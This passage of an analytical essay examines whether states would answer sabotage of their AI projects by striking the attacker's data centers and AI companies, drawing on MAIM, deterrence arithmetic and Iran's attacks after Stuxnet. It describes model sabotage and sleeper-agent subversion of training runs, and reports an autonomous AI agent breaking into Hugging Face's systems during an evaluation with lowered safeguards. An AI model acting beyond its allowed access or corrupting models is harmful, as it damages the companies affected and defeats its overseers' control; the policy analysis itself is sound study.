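# Retaliation in Kind for AI Sabotage: Strikes on the Attacking State's Data Centers, Laboratories and AI Companies

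## What does it mean to answer sabotage of an AI project in kind?

Retaliation in kind means answering an attack by striking the same sort of asset on the attacker's side. In artificial intelligence (AI), a state that has lost a project to foreign sabotage would retaliate in kind by attacking the data centers, chips, power supply, staff and companies on which the attacker's AI work depends. The first attacker is the state that carried out the original sabotage, and the sabotaged state is the one that suffered it. Private companies own most of the AI assets in the United States and many of those in China, so retaliation in kind would often damage a business, which may have had no part in the original attack.

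### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model at least as capable as the best that exist. Its central step is the training run, in which thousands of specialized chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it.

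The chips are graphics processors or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large computing sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as any cluster of neighboring buildings that runs these chips and has a shared owner or operator. Companies may use the same site to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers, so an attack aimed at a training run can also take down a service that millions of people use.

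In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest AI data center in operation at about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, only a handful of countries can supply that much power, so most AI data centers will be built there for at least the next few years. Epoch puts the typical cost near $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power and expects the most expensive site it tracks to cost more than $100 billion.

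Nobody can hide a large data center. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* says that once a nation's AI capability sits at a fixed address, an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" it. But AI depends on more than buildings. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists data, connectivity and workforce alongside energy and computing capacity.

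Some of these parts are much easier to replace than others. A company can keep copies of its weights in several places. Developers also save snapshots of a model throughout training, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*. If a run is ruined, the developer may lose only the work done since the last sound snapshot, provided that somebody can tell which snapshot that was. But replacing a wrecked building full of chips costs billions of dollars.

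### Sabotage and espionage

Security specialists usually sort attacks by whether the defender loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Banerjee and Aarne apply this scheme to AI. Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, secretly altering the model breaches integrity, and flooding a data center with traffic until it stops responding (a denial-of-service attack) takes away availability. Espionage is therefore a breach of confidentiality, while sabotage is a breach of integrity or availability. The victim of a theft still has a working model, though also a new competitor, whereas sabotage leaves the owner with a worse model or none.

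The most prominent dispute between Washington and Beijing over AI in 2026 was about copying rather than sabotage, since no American model stopped working. In September three US agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's foreign ministry called the charge unfounded, according to AP's *China Stealing American AI?*.

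Espionage and sabotage can begin with the same intrusion, because an intruder who can read a system can often damage it too. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its national time center. The Ministry of State Security alleged theft from staff devices in 2022, but Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese side emphasized the harm that damage to the facilities could have done to communications, finance and the power supply. A government that finds a foreign intruder inside an AI laboratory will also have trouble telling whether the intruder came to spy or to do damage.

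### From a spoiled calculation to a missile

The least visible form of sabotage leaves an AI project running but corrupts the model it produces. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for making a model less capable and "model subversion" for planting hidden behavior that serves the attacker's ends, as with a sleeper agent. Sabotage more broadly also includes attacks on the infrastructure around the model. Banerjee and Aarne don't cover those attacks but consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

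The nearest precedent for covertly ruining a computation is malware from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision engineering and physics calculations. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) reports that it also spread through a facility, so repeating a calculation on a second machine would probably give the same wrong answer. Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that the malware was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its operators used it against Iran years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. SentinelLABS is more cautious. It could not identify every program the malware was built to corrupt, so the exact purpose remains a matter of inference.

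A training run, like those calculations, is long, expensive and hard to check by hand. But developers test their models constantly, which is why Banerjee and Aarne think a degraded model is relatively easy to detect. Finding out why a model is weak is much harder than noticing that it is. Training runs sometimes disappoint even without interference, which can help an attacker hide sabotage.

Overt cyberattacks come next in severity. An attacker might use a wiper, software that destroys data or makes computers unusable, or might cut off a site's power. Everyone can see the outage, even if nobody can yet say who caused it. Kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks by drone or missile, are more severe still. Iran hit several data centers in 2026 and then, as the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts, declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets.

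### Has a state ever done it?

As of early December 2026 there is no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training run.

In the best-known confirmed case of interference with AI training, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, acknowledged in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with its model training (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued the intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the student had tampered with a research project in June and July of that year out of anger over how resources were allocated. ByteDance also said its official projects were unharmed, though it had an interest in saying so.

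Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage of models unlikely at current capability levels because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. Either condition could change fairly quickly, and they expect state attacks if AI becomes central to weapons.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no AI project has been sabotaged. A central component of fast16 sat in a public malware database for nearly a decade, and almost no antivirus engine flagged it. A company may not realize that an intruder ruined its training run, and if it does, it may stay quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers.

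### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of the thinking about states sabotaging one another's AI goes back to "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that rival states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

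The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. A state with sole control of such a system might develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. States in that position would rather sabotage the project than wait to see what it produced. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next.

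Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, summarized the proposal's escalation ladder when the paper appeared. The lower rungs are espionage and covert interference, in which insiders tamper with a project or hackers quietly degrade it. If covert measures fail, a state moves to overt cyberattacks on a data center's supporting systems or on nearby power plants. The last resort is kinetic strikes, which the three authors thought "likely unnecessary".

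Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder is partly a way for a state to show, by climbing one rung at a time, how worried it is and that it is prepared to go further. They want it accompanied by inspections and by talks about red lines. The original paper also advised companies to build in remote places to limit the harm to bystanders, and governments to separate destabilizing projects from the data centers that run ordinary consumer services. Critics doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival, or that states could agree on what should trigger it.

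All of this describes preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation," because a state acts out of fear of a rival's project and need not have been attacked first. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) either, because a developer that fears sabotage may hold back whether or not anyone could trace the culprit.

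A saboteur can get what it wants while staying anonymous, but a state that wants to retaliate has to know whom to hit. The ladder is also written for the state doing the sabotage, and few people have studied what the sabotaged state would do next. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open question whether sabotage would "prompt further escalation". They rate the risk of war as high in a world where states restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

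### State A and state B

Suppose state B covertly ruins a training run at a company in state A. The company loses months of work, but nobody dies and no building is damaged. The two states are not at war. A's government concludes that B was responsible and considers disabling a data center owned by a company in B.

This would be retaliation in kind because A would answer an attack on its AI assets with an attack on B's. The two acts need not match in method or size. B secretly spoiled a computation, whereas A would strike openly and, if it used a missile, could kill people and destroy equipment worth billions. A could copy B more closely by covertly ruining one of B's training runs, but B might then mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical failure and never learn that anyone had retaliated.

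A's motives may also be mixed. If the company in B is building its own frontier model, disabling its data center both punishes B for the first attack and slows a competitor. B's government would have a hard time telling retaliation from new preventive sabotage.

It matters a great deal that A correctly identifies who did it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the following week that its own models had done it, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards. An intrusion of that speed and scale could easily have been mistaken for the work of a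 foreign intelligence service.

### What A could do instead

Sanctions are the most familiar alternative. A could bar B's AI companies from its market, freeze their money or stop selling them chips. Such measures may fall on exactly the firms that a strike would hit, but they withhold something and leave B's property intact. Lawyers class most of them as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response. B can reply in the same currency. When American companies and officials complained about distillation in September 2026, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as reported by Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. (In international law a countermeasure is something narrower, an act that would normally be unlawful but is permissible, under conditions, as a way to make another state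 stop or repair its own unlawful act.)

A could also hit an unrelated target in B, such as its banks, ports or factories. Such an attack might resemble the one in March 2026 on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, which wiped thousands of the company's servers and other devices and reportedly halted its production worldwide. According to CyberScoop, Handala, a hacktivist group sympathetic to Iran, claimed responsibility. That claim does not by itself tie the attack to the Iranian government, but the attack shows that victims can be far removed from any military or AI dispute.

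Or A could do nothing in public. It might complain privately, tighten security at its laboratories and let the matter drop, perhaps because its proof came from a spy it does not want to expose. A public accusation goes one step further and risks little. China made one over its time center, three years after the alleged theft. Outsiders can rarely count the cases in which a government stays silent, and they cannot safely assume that a silent government is holding back, because it may already be retaliating in secret.

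## Why would a state strike the attacker's AI companies instead of something else?

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished two reasons for answering an escalation. A government may need to win back an advantage, or it may want to punish a breach of the rules and warn against another. He thought China entered the Korean War mainly out of a military need to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea, while the American air strikes on North Vietnam after the Tonkin Gulf incident of 1964 followed from a diplomatic judgment about what response was appropriate.

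A sabotaged state could want both to punish the attacker and to make up for the months it lost. Closing the attacker's ports would punish it but wouldn't recover the lost time, whereas striking its data centers might punish it and also offset the delay by slowing its AI work. No government has publicly faced this choice over AI, so the case for each motive rests on older thinking about reprisals and on studies of how people respond to cyberattacks.

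### Getting the lead back

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They were writing about preventive sabotage, but a state that has just lost its AI lead to sabotage has the same fear of falling behind, and also a grievance against the attacker.

A simple sum illustrates what such a state might hope for. Suppose A's project is G months ahead of B's. Sabotage delays A by a months, and A's reply delays B by b months. Then:

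A's new lead = G + b − a

Suppose A leads B by six months (G = 6) and sabotage delays A by six months (a = 6). A's lead falls to zero. If A then delays B by six months, it regains its original lead, but both projects finish six months late.

Now let b be 2, perhaps because B defends its sites well or can quickly replace what it loses. A's lead is only 6 + 2 − 6 = 2. A has recovered a third of what it lost, after running all the risks of attacking another power. A low b is quite plausible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that some AI progress comes from better algorithms and hardware, which don't depend on large clusters in particular places. B's government could also give its surviving chips to its best laboratory.

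A could also overshoot. If b were 12, A's lead would double to twelve months, and a government that cares only about its lead has no reason to stop at six months.

The sum also provides the best argument for doing something else. A month that A saves on its own repairs adds exactly as much to its lead as a month of delay inflicted on B. If A's government lends the damaged company enough computing capacity to cut the delay from six months to two, A leads by four months without attacking anyone. That is a larger lead than the strike produces when b is 2. Refusing to sell B chips would also delay B, though more slowly than a strike.

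A cyber reply can also deprive A of intelligence on B's project. To damage a training cluster over a network, A needs access to it, and A has probably been using that access to spy. Once something breaks, B's engineers will look for the cause and may cut off the access. A would then lose its source just when it most wanted to know whether it had delayed B by two months or twelve.

A may not have a way in at all. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts played cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. In the game about Russia, a player in a cyber role warned that options against Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. Keeping attacks ready "on the shelf" would mean pulling people off intelligence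 collection.

### Keeping the reply in proportion

Schelling noticed that governments like to answer "in the same currency." If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington thought first of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. He compared this to tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it, because the dog learns more from a punishment that resembles the offense. A would also not have to work out how many ships or banks a ruined training run is worth if it hit AI assets in return for an attack on its own.

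But proportion depends on the means of attack as well as the target. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, argue that if states come to see cyberattacks and physical attacks as different in kind, moving from one to the other may look like escalation even when the damage is the same. If A responds to a corrupted calculation by firing a missile at B's data center, B is likely to care more about the use of a missile than about the choice of target.

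Players in the CSIS games struggled to decide what response would be proportional. One asked what would count as tit for tat, and another proposed responding proportionally "once we're able to identify what the proportional response is." In the Russia game, a participant doubted that a reply in kind would hurt Russia as much, since Russians are used to things being offline. AI could produce the same mismatch. If B's economy depends less on AI than A's does, a six-month delay on each side would offset the other in the AI race but hurt B less.

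Copying an attack is sometimes worthless or repugnant. Harding and colleagues give the example of the data breach at Anthem, an American health insurer. They write that the United States is unlikely to steal the records of millions of Chinese citizens in return, because that would offend American values and achieve little in a country with so little privacy. They want governments to consider the whole pattern of a rival's attacks and respond with whatever tools are suitable.

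In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Harding called a cyber response "far from the only option." She would have Washington refuse to hit civilian critical infrastructure and threaten severe economic or military measures instead. Knake, writing in *Foreign Affairs* after Russian hackers entered American government networks through SolarWinds software, wanted a reply that was "in some way proportional" but did not repeat Moscow's bad behavior, according to a summary by Russia Matters. (Proportionality in international law is a separate matter with its own tests.)

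### Hurting companies with influence

A might also choose B's AI companies because their owners have access to B's leaders. Losing a data center could cost the owners billions, and the officials who ordered the sabotage would have to explain the loss. The usual penalties for hacking rarely affect people with that much influence. Harding and colleagues observe that when the United States indicts Chinese hackers for stealing trade secrets, the hackers lose the chance to vacation at Disney World, while the victim's business may have closed.

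This motive depends on a guess about B's domestic politics that could easily be wrong. Executives who had no part in the sabotage might press their government for revenge and a bailout as readily as for restraint. A strike on one laboratory would also send some of its customers to its competitors in B, giving those competitors less reason to complain to their government.

Sanctions leave A more to bargain with than strikes do, because A can lift them if B backs down but can't restore a burned building. Against a large trading partner, though, sanctions hurt both sides. Players in the CSIS game about China recognized that economic measures would hurt the United States badly, and only a quarter of them proposed any in their written answers.

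### Marking a limit

President Johnson went on television in August 1964, while American aircraft were attacking North Vietnam, to call the response "limited and fitting" and say that the United States sought no wider war. Schelling used the episode to show how a government can signal through a reprisal what it will and won't do. He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate openly have to bargain through their actions, so the limits they observe must be easy to recognize. Both sides in the Second World War could understand "no gas," whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

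The limit "only AI assets" has some of that simplicity. If A disabled a data center but left B's banks, hospitals and bases alone, it would show that it could hurt B and that it meant to stop there.

The boundary is less clear than Schelling's, however. A training site may also serve ordinary customers, and its power station may heat homes, so B might well decide that A had gone beyond AI targets. Harding and colleagues warn that cyber conflict has few settled rules, so an attacker may read a measured reply as a push toward war, or as weakness.

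The Tonkin Gulf reply is also a poor example to cite in favor of the method. The United States was fighting a major war in Vietnam within a year, and one of the two reported naval attacks that prompted the air strikes almost certainly never happened.

Schelling thought that a state could sometimes communicate more by breaking the pattern. Israel had usually answered Syrian artillery with ground fire, but when the Syrians shelled civilians in late 1964, it sent aircraft. Schelling had heard that this was partly because a serious departure from routine deserved one in return. If A wants B to understand that sabotaging AI projects is intolerable, it may do better with a peaceful but conspicuously disproportionate response, such as suspending trade talks or expelling B's ambassador.

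### Satisfying a demand for fairness

Policymakers tend to view replies in kind as "fair play," according to Schmitt and Johnson, in *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations*, and assume that such replies must be lawful. (They often carry less legal risk than other replies, but Schmitt and Johnson conclude that the law does not always permit them.)

Ordinary people also seem to favor retaliation in kind, up to a point. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans about hypothetical cyberattacks. Respondents supported retaliation in kind and favored harsher responses as the damage and deaths increased. But Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel and found strong support for retaliation only when a cyberattack killed people. Deaths increased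 support by making people angry. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that Americans were skeptical about retaliating for that intrusion, which was real and very large.

A spoiled training run kills nobody, and most voters would never notice it. Pressure for a fair response would more likely come from the company, its investors and security officials, unless the sabotage interrupted a service that people used every day. A covert response would do little to satisfy the public anyway. As one player in a CSIS game said of covert cyber operations, "Nobody's gonna know about it." Publicly accusing the attacker and helping the damaged company might satisfy more people at less risk.

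A fair response can still be useless. Science News' *Choosing the right cyberattack response is a complicated game* describes a study that treated cyberattacks as games between an attacker and a victim and found situations in which swift retaliation achieves nothing.

### When does sabotage stop paying?

The quantities in the lead sum also show how much retaliation B would have to expect before sabotage became pointless. Assume that B cares only about its position relative to A. Sabotage gains B a months. With probability p, A retaliates, and B expects that reply to cost it b months. B's expected gain is therefore a − p × b, and B gains nothing if:

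p × b ≥ a

In words, the probability of retaliation times the delay B expects from it must at least equal the delay B inflicts. Like the lead sum, this is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose, as before, that B's sabotage delays A by six months. If A's reply would also delay B by six months, B still comes out ahead on average unless the reply is certain. At even odds, the reply would have to delay B by twelve months to cancel the gain. If A can delay B by only two months, B gains even when the reply is certain. An equal reply can therefore restore A's lead afterward, but the prospect of one removes B's incentive to attack only if B is sure it will come. To make up for any doubt, A would have to threaten more harm than it suffered, which is hard to reconcile with proportionality.

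It is usually very uncertain whether A will retaliate, because A has to notice the sabotage, identify B and then decide to hit back. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 50%, each assuming that A has completed the one before. Then p is 28%, and the retaliation would have to set B back more than 21 months. B can lower these chances by working quietly. *Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reported a survey experiment in which the certainty and timing of attribution affected public support for retaliation more than the means or effects of the attack did.

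*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, derives a related condition for a nuclear first strike. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy before it can respond, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is a fixed cost of acting. The prize must be larger if a disarming strike is less likely or the war would be worse. In the paper's AI race, the loser has no second strike, and the expected harm from a disaster doesn't affect when a player deploys its system.

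If state B sabotages state A's unfinished AI project, A can still retaliate because it has its hackers and missiles. But A's threat to delay B's own project will do very little to deter B if B expects to finish a decisive system before A can work out who ruined its training run.

Both calculations leave out other competitors. Suppose a third state, C, starts eight months behind A and two months behind B. If A and B each lose six months, A still leads B by six months, but its lead over C shrinks to two months, and B falls four months behind C.

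They also leave out absolute losses. Each country goes six months without the income or discoveries its new model would have produced, and at least one of them may have to pay for a wrecked site. Someone who thinks the race itself is dangerous might welcome the delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence could buy time for safety research, though they also fear it could lead to nuclear escalation.

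The sums also leave out the technicians a missile might kill, the people who rely on the services it cuts off, and the chance that B strikes again. An earlier part of the CSIS playbook attributes Washington's reluctance to retaliate to the huge number of American systems open to attack and to weak defenses at home.

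## Were Iran's attacks on Aramco, American banks and Las Vegas Sands an answer to Stuxnet?

Iran lost part of its prized nuclear program to sabotage and then, according to the United States, attacked the Saudi oil producer Aramco, dozens of American banks and the casino operator Las Vegas Sands. It is the best-documented example of a state accused of attacking foreign companies after the sabotage of a technical program. The evidence that Iran was retaliating is fairly good for the banks and mixed for Aramco. The attack on Sands was probably a response to something its owner had said.

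### The damage to Iran

The United States and Israel aimed Stuxnet at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of that model often failed, but not usually in such numbers.

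Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Estimates of how much this hurt differ. The same three analysts later found that Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But they also thought Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, according to Iran Times, which would make the loss more serious. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018), a Carnegie Endowment report, put the setback at more than a year. That is hard to reconcile with a growing stockpile, unless it refers mainly to Iran's plans to expand the plant.

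Iran publicly admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict edited by Jason Healey, describes this as out of character for a government that disclosed little about its nuclear work.

An attack less famous than Stuxnet matters more for the Aramco case. In late April 2012, malware that investigators called Wiper erased hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. The security firm Kaspersky examined several of the disks. *What was that Wiper thing?*, published on its research site, Securelist, reports that almost nothing survived on them, not even the malware. Kaspersky noticed file names in the style of Stuxnet but could not establish a connection. Anderson and Sadjadpour write that Israel reportedly carried out the attack.

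By the summer of 2012, Iran had other recent grievances to avenge besides Stuxnet. Unknown assassins had killed several of its nuclear scientists since 2010. In June 2012 the New York Times described how President Obama had secretly ordered cyberattacks on the enrichment program. Iranian officials also found new evidence that year of American preparations to spy on or attack their networks, according to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015).

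### Saudi Aramco, August 2012

On August 15, 2012, a virus later known as Shamoon wiped three-quarters of Aramco's PCs and replaced their files with an image of a burning American flag. More than 55,000 employees were at home that morning, preparing for one of the holiest nights of the Islamic year. Perlroth (2012) reported in *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* that someone with privileged access to the company's network had released the virus.

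Aramco said the attack damaged about 30,000 workstations, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* gives 35,000. The company announced that it had restored its main internal services and that employees had returned to work on August 25 (The Register, 2012). The recovery was probably less complete than the announcement suggested, because two days later The Washington Times (2012) found one of Aramco's websites still down, and the newspaper's emails to Aramco's headquarters bounced.

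Aramco had to replace the hard drives of tens of thousands of PCs, and Anderson and Sadjadpour estimate the damage at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The company kept producing oil because its production control systems were on separate networks. About two weeks later a similar attack hit RasGas, a Qatari gas company part-owned by ExxonMobil.

Unnamed American intelligence officials blamed Iran for the attack but offered no specific evidence, Perlroth noted. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta discussed the attack in a speech about cyber threats but did not directly accuse Iran, according to Brookings' *In Saudi Arabia and Israel, Signals That Iran Has Retaliation in Works*. *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, records that neither researchers nor officials have named the individuals responsible.

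The clearest official attribution of Shamoon to Iran comes from a briefing that the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for its director in April 2013, ahead of a meeting with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Edward Snowden leaked the briefing, and The Intercept published it in 2015. *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* describes Shamoon as the first destructive attack that the NSA had seen from Iran. It adds that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry in April 2012 and had shown "a clear ability to learn" from others.

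The passage explains how Iran acquired the technique but gives no reason for the choice of Aramco, so it doesn't confirm that Shamoon was revenge for Wiper. The briefing's previous paragraph plainly calls the bank attacks retaliation, and the briefing would probably have used the same word for Aramco if evidence for it had been available.

There is still reasonable circumstantial evidence for revenge. Wiper and Shamoon struck less than four months apart, and both destroyed data on office computers at national oil companies. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Perlroth that the attackers' message was to expect retaliation "if you mess with us". Anderson and Sadjadpour also think Wiper inspired Shamoon and that Iran may have been retaliating for attacks on its oil industry.

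Similar methods are weaker evidence than they look, because attackers copy what works. According to a separate Securelist post, Kaspersky's researchers found enough technical differences to conclude that Shamoon was a different program, more likely a copycat and the work of amateurs. Anderson and Sadjadpour think the attack was simple enough for one person to have carried out without a state's help.

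The group that claimed the Aramco attack, the Cutting Sword of Justice, gave a different motive, saying it was protesting against Saudi support for "oppressive measures" in Syria, Bahrain, Yemen and other Arab countries. Later events made this more believable, though such claims are often cover stories. Shamoon hit Saudi Arabia again between November 2016 and January 2017, this time with references to Yemen and a picture of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian child refugee who drowned. Anderson and Sadjadpour read this second wave as a response to Saudi policy in Syria and Yemen. If they are right, Iran used the same malware in a dispute unrelated to Natanz.

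Carr (2012), in *Ridiculous Administration Premise on U.S., Iran, and Saudi Aramco*, believed that Iran attacked Aramco to warn Saudi Arabia not to pump more oil to fill the gap left as sanctions cut Iran's exports. The European Union's embargo had taken full effect six weeks before the attack. Carr thought it absurd that a country would avenge American cyberattacks by hitting a different nation.

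I don't think that last point holds, and Anderson and Sadjadpour give a reason why.

Iran could do little serious harm to the United States itself, whereas Saudi Arabia was an American ally with weak defenses. But Carr's theory exposes a flaw in the oil-for-oil argument, because an attacker angry about Saudi oil output would be as likely to pick Aramco as one avenging Iran's oil ministry. The choice of an oil company therefore favors neither explanation.

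Brookings interpreted Shamoon as a signal of how Iran would fight if the United States or Israel attacked its nuclear facilities. On that reading, Iran was trying to deter a future attack and was not necessarily retaliating for an earlier one.

If Shamoon was revenge for Wiper, it came close to retaliation in kind, because both attacks wiped disks in the oil industry. But Shamoon hit Saudi Arabia, and nobody has produced evidence that Saudi Arabia attacked Iran's oil ministry or Natanz. Its target, Aramco, was also owned by the Saudi state. The equivalent in AI would be for state A to answer state B's sabotage by wiping the computers of a government-owned laboratory in a country allied with B. Shamoon is therefore a poor precedent for an attack on a private company in the state that carried out the sabotage.

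### American banks, 2011 to 2013

Operation Ababil, a campaign of denial-of-service attacks on the websites of American banks, fits that description much better. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, from March 2016. It dates the first attacks to about December 2011. They were sporadic until September 2012, then almost weekly, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during American business hours. By about May 2013 the attackers had hit 46 companies, most of them financial, on more than 176 days. The department noted that these are allegations.

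The traffic came from thousands of computers that the hackers had taken over. At its peak it reached 140 gigabits per second, about three times what the banks could handle, according to FBI figures that Anderson and Sadjadpour cite. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online. The hackers stole no customer data, but the banks spent tens of millions of dollars responding to the attacks. The banks' defenses improved as the campaign went on, and another attempt in July 2013 had little visible effect.

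Iran's role is better established here than in the Aramco case. In October 2012, *U.S. suspects Iran behind wave of cyberattacks* (Shanker and Sanger, 2012) reported that American intelligence officials were "increasingly convinced" of Iran's role. Six months later, the NSA briefing treated it as fact. The indictment then named seven men and alleged that they worked for two companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that oversees most of the country's offensive hacking. One allegedly earned credit for this work toward his compulsory military service.

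Iran denied the attacks. The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks* quotes Iran's claim that it had never had "dangerous actions in cyberspace" on its agenda. But according to Anderson and Sadjadpour, a foreign ministry official also said that a government which had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities was in no position to accuse Iranians. The official thus connected the two sets of attacks without admitting Iran's responsibility.

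The NSA briefing contains the most direct evidence of motive in any of the three cases. It says intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials were aware of them. The agency prepared the briefing for its own director, so it was not trying to persuade the public. But the claim is only one sentence long, and the intercepts remain secret. The officials may have known about the attacks without ordering them, and "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, the killing of scientists, or sanctions over the nuclear program. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) reports that an NSA spokesperson, when asked about the document, declined to discuss the motives of those who threaten the United States.

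Sanctions are the most plausible rival explanation. Congress passed sanctions against Iran's central bank in December 2011, the same month the first attacks began, according to the indictment. Other Western measures cut many Iranian banks off from international payments in 2012. If Iran was responding to those measures, it was answering pressure on its banks with pressure on American banks, which is closer to retaliation in kind than a response to Stuxnet would be.

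The attackers, who called themselves the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, gave another reason. In September 2012 they said they were protesting against *Innocence of Muslims*, an American-made video that mocked the Prophet Muhammad. If the indictment's dates are correct, the attacks began months before the video appeared online, so the video could explain the escalation in September but not the start of the campaign.

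Given the NSA's sentence, the most likely motive is still retaliation for pressure on the nuclear program, though sabotage and sanctions are hard to separate. If sabotage was the main grievance, Iran retaliated, but not in kind, since it answered physical damage to a government plant with temporary outages at private companies in an unrelated industry. The attacks also did nothing to restore Iran's position (b was zero in the earlier lead sum), because an outage at a bank in New York could not speed up work at Natanz or slow down the people sabotaging it.

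### Las Vegas Sands, February 2014

In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the billionaire who controlled Las Vegas Sands, publicly suggested that the United States drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian desert and threaten to drop the next one on Tehran. About two weeks later Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, said that the American government "should slap these prating people in the mouth" (The Jewish Press, 2014).

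Hackers began probing the company's casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, in January 2014, then moved on to Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Sun. On February 10 they released malware that wiped three-quarters of the company's Las Vegas servers. Recovery and repairs eventually cost $40 million, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation cited by Tablet. Email and most phones stopped working, but hotel key cards and elevators did not. The Las Vegas Sun says the slot machines kept running, but the Los Angeles Times (2015) says the hackers froze the servers behind them.

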